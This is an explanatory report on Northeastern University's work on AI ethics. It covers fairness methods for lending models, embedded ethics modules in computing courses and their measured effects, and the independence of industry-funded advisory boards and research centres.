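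Basl and colleagues propose safeguards against this. An organization should work with the most affected communities to identify all the relevant principles. It should compromise only when another consideration of justice is important enough in that context to justify it. Basl told Northeastern University that the aim was to make companies "reflect cohesively across their values instead of trying to pick and choose".

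A lender that rejects a fairer model only because the model would earn slightly less has broken the rule about compromises, because profit is not a consideration of justice.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes how US lenders check their models for fairness, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in finance. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years, and every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams look for variables that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. They also test riskier models for disparate impact, an unequal effect on a protected group that the lender must be able to justify. If they find such an effect, many search for a less discriminatory model that predicts about as well.

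Lenders have ways to test for fairness, but they set very different standards. Some build thousands of candidate models and accept a 1 or 2% loss in performance to reduce a disparity. Others only try removing one variable at a time, and several accept no loss at all. One interviewee objected that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss for fairness.

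Business executives make the final decision. Some fair lending teams mostly write documents that defend a disparity to regulators, often by citing lost profit or common industry practice. Such a document would fail the 2021 rule, but no examiner enforces that rule.

Examiners made the difference in lending. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that they worried more about regular inspections than about lawsuits, and that without regulation much of the work wouldn't happen. The sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Basl and Sandler had suggested might step in on AI, has removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit. Courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact, but lenders now have less reason to expect examiners to check for it.

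### Does it help to ask the people affected?

Affected communities could notice a convenient choice that insiders miss, but companies seldom involve them early enough. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that companies now consult users more often, but usually through intermediaries such as user researchers and late in development, when the core features are settled. Basl and colleagues, by contrast, want communities to help choose the principles.

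People consulted about fairness may also disagree. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness metrics for different features of the people a system judges, such as sex or age. The most popular metric, counterfactual fairness, requires that a decision would have been the same if the feature had been different, but it accounted for only 31 of the 128 choices. Participants also often wanted different metrics for different features. Consultation can show an organization what it has overlooked, but somebody still has to choose a metric and give reasons for the choice.

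Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose a way to connect those reasons to a metric. An organization asks what purpose the concept of fairness serves in its setting, chooses the more specific conception that best serves that purpose, and derives a metric from it. For bank loans, they use John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Simulations show that equal approval rates can harm disadvantaged groups by giving many people loans they can't repay. On this view, the bank should equalize the rate of false positives, meaning loans that end in default.

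This supplies the step missing from the 2021 lending example. The bank still has to choose a theory of justice, and a different theory would produce a different metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the argument they build on never defends the choice of Rawls. But the bank's reasoning is now written down, so a critic can dispute a specific part of it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare unjustified metrics to greenwashing, in which a company publishes only the environmental figures that make it look good. An auditor could guard against this by asking which fairness metrics a company calculated but didn't report.

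### Has practice caught up since 2021?

Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing used to depend on a few motivated individuals, and that many companies now have established procedures for it. But more than 100 of the 161 studies described guidance as too abstract to apply to development work. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to defend their model. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how people work than of whether the products became fairer.

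Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question the idea that principles lead step by step to practice. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees shared a commitment to ending exploitation but disagreed about what responsible action required, because their professions and institutions led them to notice different problems. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think people also revise their principles when they work with particular data and users.

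Basl and colleagues allow for some of this, since they want organizations to keep monitoring and improving how they apply a principle. The harder challenge is that choices that look technical can settle an ethical question before anyone applies the method. For example, a developer might treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, though the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. By doing so, the developer decides whom the police may investigate. An organization should therefore start the 2021 method before its engineers choose the data, and return to it whenever they change what the system measures.

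## How does Northeastern train and advise people to do this work?

The 2021 method needs people who notice when a choice of data settles an ethical question. In both reports, Sandler and Basl say ethics committees also need a developed field of AI ethics to draw on. Northeastern tries to build that field by training researchers, computing students and teachers. It also advises organizations that have to make decisions now.

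### What an ethics ecosystem contains

*Building an ethics ecosystem for AI and big data* (Silverman, 2024) summarizes a workshop in which Basl described four recurring mistakes. People borrow ethical tools, such as informed consent, that don't fit AI. Ethicists and policymakers give advice without understanding the technology, and technologists overlook the nuances of ethical principles. Developers fail to involve the people with a stake in the system.

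Basl doubts that urging individuals to avoid all four mistakes will work. He proposes an ethics ecosystem, which "distributes the task and responsibility of doing ethics" among six connected parts. A hypothetical hospital illustrates what each part does. It buys software to predict which patients will miss appointments, so that it can double-book their slots.

| Part of the ecosystem | What it does | What could go wrong at the hospital without it |
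|---|---|---|
| Everyday tools | Give staff checklists and protocols | Nobody compares error rates before the software goes live |
| Policy and regulation | Reward use of the tools and penalize violations | Staff skip the checklist in a busy week |
| Training and education | Teach practitioners to use the tools | Staff tick a box marked "fair" without knowing what to look for |
| Interdisciplinary experts | Carry knowledge between fields | The data team never learns that many missed appointments come from poor bus service |
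| Research | Finds answers to new problems | The checklist has no entry for double-booking by prediction |
| Shared vocabulary | Lets people discuss the same problem | The vendor means equal accuracy by "fair", and patients mean equal waiting times |

Medicine has review boards, ethics training and shared terms. Basl said in 2024 that AI had nothing so structured. He thought the closest thing to everyday tools in the United States was the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

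Sandler compares Northeastern's programs to the creation of bioethics in the 1970s, and the comparison explains why he wants to train researchers before anyone has settled the answers. But bioethics also benefited from laws requiring hospitals and universities to review research, which created work for people with the right training. A university that teaches AI ethics can't make companies hire its graduates or listen to them.

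### AIDE Summer

The Ethics Institute trains researchers through AIDE Summer (AI and Data Ethics), a nine-week program in Boston for graduate students, mostly in philosophy. Northeastern University's *Summer Training Program to Expand the AI and Data Ethics Research Community* describes the program's primary aim as contributing to "societal capacity" to develop AI responsibly, a broader goal than building ethics capacity within a single organization.

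About a dozen students took part in 2023, according to Northeastern Global News' *Is facial recognition identifying you?*. They studied the technology and topics such as algorithmic fairness, presented arguments about each day's reading, and developed a thesis of their own. Clint Hurshman, from the University of Kansas, argued that facial recognition in public places is a serious privacy problem even under some alternative theories of privacy. A committee could use an argument like that without first agreeing on which theory is right.

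Anja Chivukula, from the University of Southern California, asked how "dog whistles" affect the training of language models. These are words that look harmless but carry a coded political meaning, as when neo-Nazis use "cosmopolitan" to mean Jews. A developer who removed only obvious slurs from the training data would miss dog whistles.

The US National Science Foundation gave the program two grants totalling $359,249. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and computer scientist who helps lead the program, expected the money to last three years. In 2024, participants who could legally work in the United States received $10,000 for the summer, according to Northeastern University's *2024 Summer Training Program*. Participants wrote a research paper with a faculty mentor and attended workshops on skills such as writing grant proposals and working with industry.

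The program has since added the philosophy of science of AI, which is now part of its full name (Northeastern Ethics Institute, *AIDE Summer*). Philosophers of science were especially welcome to apply for summer 2026 (PhilEvents, *CFP*). New funding came from Northeastern's computing college and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which awarded $400,000 for AIDE Summer and a related institute on metascience, the study of how research works (Sloan Foundation, 2025). The grant is part of the foundation's initiative on AI in science, so the change of funder may partly explain the change of subject. Philosophy of science can still help an ethics committee judge, for example, whether a tool's accuracy in one hospital is good evidence that it will work in another.

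Sandler shares this work with others. Northeastern University's *Summer 2025 Workshop* lists him as an organizer alongside Basl and Creel, and Creel is the named investigator on the Sloan grant.

Northeastern describes what the participants study but not where they go afterwards, so it is unclear how many now work in AI ethics or advise organizations.

### Ethics inside computing courses

In *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025) describe embedded ethics, a way to reach future engineers, most of whom will never attend a graduate seminar in ethics. An ethics expert and a computer scientist typically write a short module together and teach it in an existing technical course, usually over one or two class periods. The essay comes from Northeastern's Value Analysis in Design team and Harvard's Embedded EthiCS team. Harvard began with four modules by one graduate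 student and now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year.

Northeastern's approach rests on an argument that the philosopher Vance Ricks sets out in *Value Analysis Design* (2023), slides for a teaching workshop: all technology involves design, all design involves choices among options, and all choices reflect values. The last step is doubtful if "values" means moral values, because a programmer may choose between two sorting methods only for speed. But the teaching depends only on a weaker claim, that some design choices matter morally and that engineers may miss them if they don't look.

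One module, in a fall 2021 machine learning course, took two 100-minute sessions. In the first, small groups of students worked out what makes treatment fair and what makes an outcome fair. They then played *Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game about hiring, and discussed whether any group had found a procedure that was fair in both ways. In the second session, students learned to identify the people a system affects and the values that might conflict. For homework, they applied this to an imaginary university admissions algorithm.

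Many students think that technology is a neutral tool, that a compliance team can deal with ethics later, or that the law settles what is right. The teachers hope to change these beliefs, which would also weaken the committees Sandler and Basl propose, because an engineer who thinks ethics is somebody else's job might send a risky product for expedited review.

The Institute also trains teachers. Northeastern University's *2025 Summer Training Program on Responsible Computing Education* invited pairs of teachers from different disciplines at minority-serving institutions. They received $2,000 each, funded by the Mozilla Foundation, and planned programs for their own universities. The sessions covered teaching methods and practical matters such as winning support from administrators.

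### What the modules changed

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues tested Northeastern's modules in five courses in fall 2021. Sandler is one of the 13 authors, most of whom had a stake in the result because they worked on the program or taught at Northeastern. But the team registered its hypotheses and rules for excluding responses in advance.

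Students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 before and after the modules. Of the 416 students enrolled in the courses, 189 provided a usable pair of responses.

| Statement, paraphrased | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
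| Designers need to work with experts from several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement, about how confident students had been before university, served as a check because no module could change that. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, and the ratings for considering moral implications and for working with other experts rose by no more than that. When Kopec and colleagues compared the other changes with the check, only those on values in design and on the law remained statistically significant.

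Before the modules, 64% of students already chose the highest level of agreement with the statement that designers should consider moral implications, so they had little room to improve. A finer scale might have detected more change.

Afterwards, students also tended to agree that the module had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03) and would help them find assistance (3.88). To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers also asked whether the module had made them better programmers, and the average was 2.58. This is somewhat reassuring, but students who wanted to please an ethics teacher would have had little reason to say that their programming had improved.

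The study had no comparison group, so the rest of the semester may have caused some of the change. It measured attitudes soon after the teaching, and Kopec and colleagues say only longer studies could confirm lasting effects. The study is decent evidence that a few hours of teaching shifted two beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the students later built better systems or objected to bad ones.

The effects are easier to see inside the university. Northeastern hired two permanent teachers jointly in philosophy and computer science, for whom teaching the modules counts as one course. It also has a combined major in the two subjects with more than 200 students. In their 2025 essay, Basl and colleagues say the modules built the relationship between departments that made the major possible, though they don't directly credit the modules for it.

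A company that hires these graduates still has to give them the time and authority to use what they learned. Teaching inside companies is also difficult. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (2024) reports that teachers running workshops at Meta couldn't get the information about its algorithms that they needed to write realistic cases, and that reorganizations disrupted the work. Kopec and colleagues planned modules for industry because most people who design AI have already left university, but their published results cover only students.

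### Advice for organizations

Most of Northeastern's advice to companies comes from the Institute for Experiential AI, which is separate from Sandler's Ethics Institute. In July 2022 it launched an AI Ethics Advisory Board of more than 40 experts from universities, companies and other organizations. Northeastern University's *John Basl, Ronald Sandler, and Sina Fazelpour Named Experts* lists Sandler as a member. The co-chairs were Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, and Cansu Canca, a philosopher who had founded the consultancy AI Ethics Lab.

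A company brings the board a question, and a small group with relevant expertise works on it. Canca said in Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future* that the board is "not a review board or a compliance board", so it differs from the committees in the 2019 report whose approval a project needs. The board may suit a small firm that can't afford its own experts, but an outside group that waits for questions won't hear about problems the firm hasn't noticed.

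Canca also directs the institute's Responsible AI Practice, which assesses how well companies handle AI ethics, helps them set up governance and trains their staff. In *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?* (Northeastern Global News, 2024), she says companies often bring her a model and ask whether it is fair. She replies that the question means nothing until they define fairness for that project, and that they must then turn the definition into "a design action". This approach is close to the method Basl and Sandler proposed in 2021.

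Little is known about what clients did with the advice. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Case Studies* includes an audit of an insurer's system for predicting how long-term disability claims will be resolved. The auditors interviewed stakeholders, tested for unfairness to groups and individuals, and then recommended ways to reduce bias and monitor the system. The summary doesn't report the size of any bias they found or whether the insurer followed the recommendations. Another summary describes six months of advice to a financial firm, including the design of an external ethics board, but doesn't mention whether the board ever met. These are the adviser's own promotional accounts, and none reports a measured improvement in how a system treated people.

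### CRAIG, a research center that companies help fund

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) brings together Northeastern, Ohio State, Baylor and Rutgers universities. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, leads the center (Ohio State Translational Data Analytics Institute, *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI*, 2025). Basl represents Northeastern. The university announced the center in November 2025 in *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center* (Northeastern Global News), which quotes Basl and Canca but doesn't mention Sandler.

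The NSF pays for the center's administration, and companies pay for its research. Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* lists 11 industry members, including Meta, Ford and Merck. A large company pays $50,000 and gets two votes on the advisory board, while a smaller one pays $25,000 and gets one. The center also plans to support 30 doctoral researchers over five years, which would add to the supply of experts that Basl's ecosystem needs.

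### Can paid advice stay independent?

The Institute for Experiential AI promises clients "conflict-free" guidance in *AI Ethics Advisory Board*. Kelly (2022) reports in *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* that clients pay a consulting fee for the experts' time, and that the chairs may decline a request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. That rule could exclude an expert who owns shares in the client, but it can't remove the conflict the fee creates, because an adviser who tells an insurer to scrap a profitable model may not be hired again. Professors with university salaries have less to lose than a consulting firm like Accenture, but their institute still wants clients.

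The institute also builds AI for companies. One project automatically grades recorded job interviews. In its project summary, the institute says the system improves fairness in hiring but gives no figures. Someone outside the institute should check this claim.

Baeza-Yates said in TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* that clients may ignore the board's recommendations, but the board may publicize them if the technology is risky. This would give the board some influence over a client that has already paid. It might also deter the companies that most need advice. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, told TechTarget that many companies would rather keep such discussions in-house. There seems to be no public example of the board publicizing a recommendation for this reason.

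At CRAIG, companies identify problems, and academics then propose research on them. Canca says this lets the center work with full academic rigor "without raising any doubt that industry influences our research or our objectivity". But Ohio State University tells prospective members that they "directly shape the center’s research agenda" by funding and voting on projects.

Both statements could be true if Canca means only the methods and findings. Companies would still influence which questions the researchers study. The four projects for 2026–27, all led from Ohio State, cover data access by AI agents, security testing, control of agents while they run, and management techniques for scaling up responsible AI. All four are useful and help companies use AI more safely, but a member is less likely to vote for a study of whether insurers should use AI on disability claims at all.

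Basl wants to study what happens when every employer uses the same hiring model, so that an applicant it wrongly rejects can't get hired anywhere. The same problem arises in insurance and finance, and studying it could be less comfortable for members. His project isn't among the four, but he may not have proposed it yet, so its absence doesn't prove anything about the members' motives. CRAIG could let outsiders judge by publishing the proposals that its members turn down.
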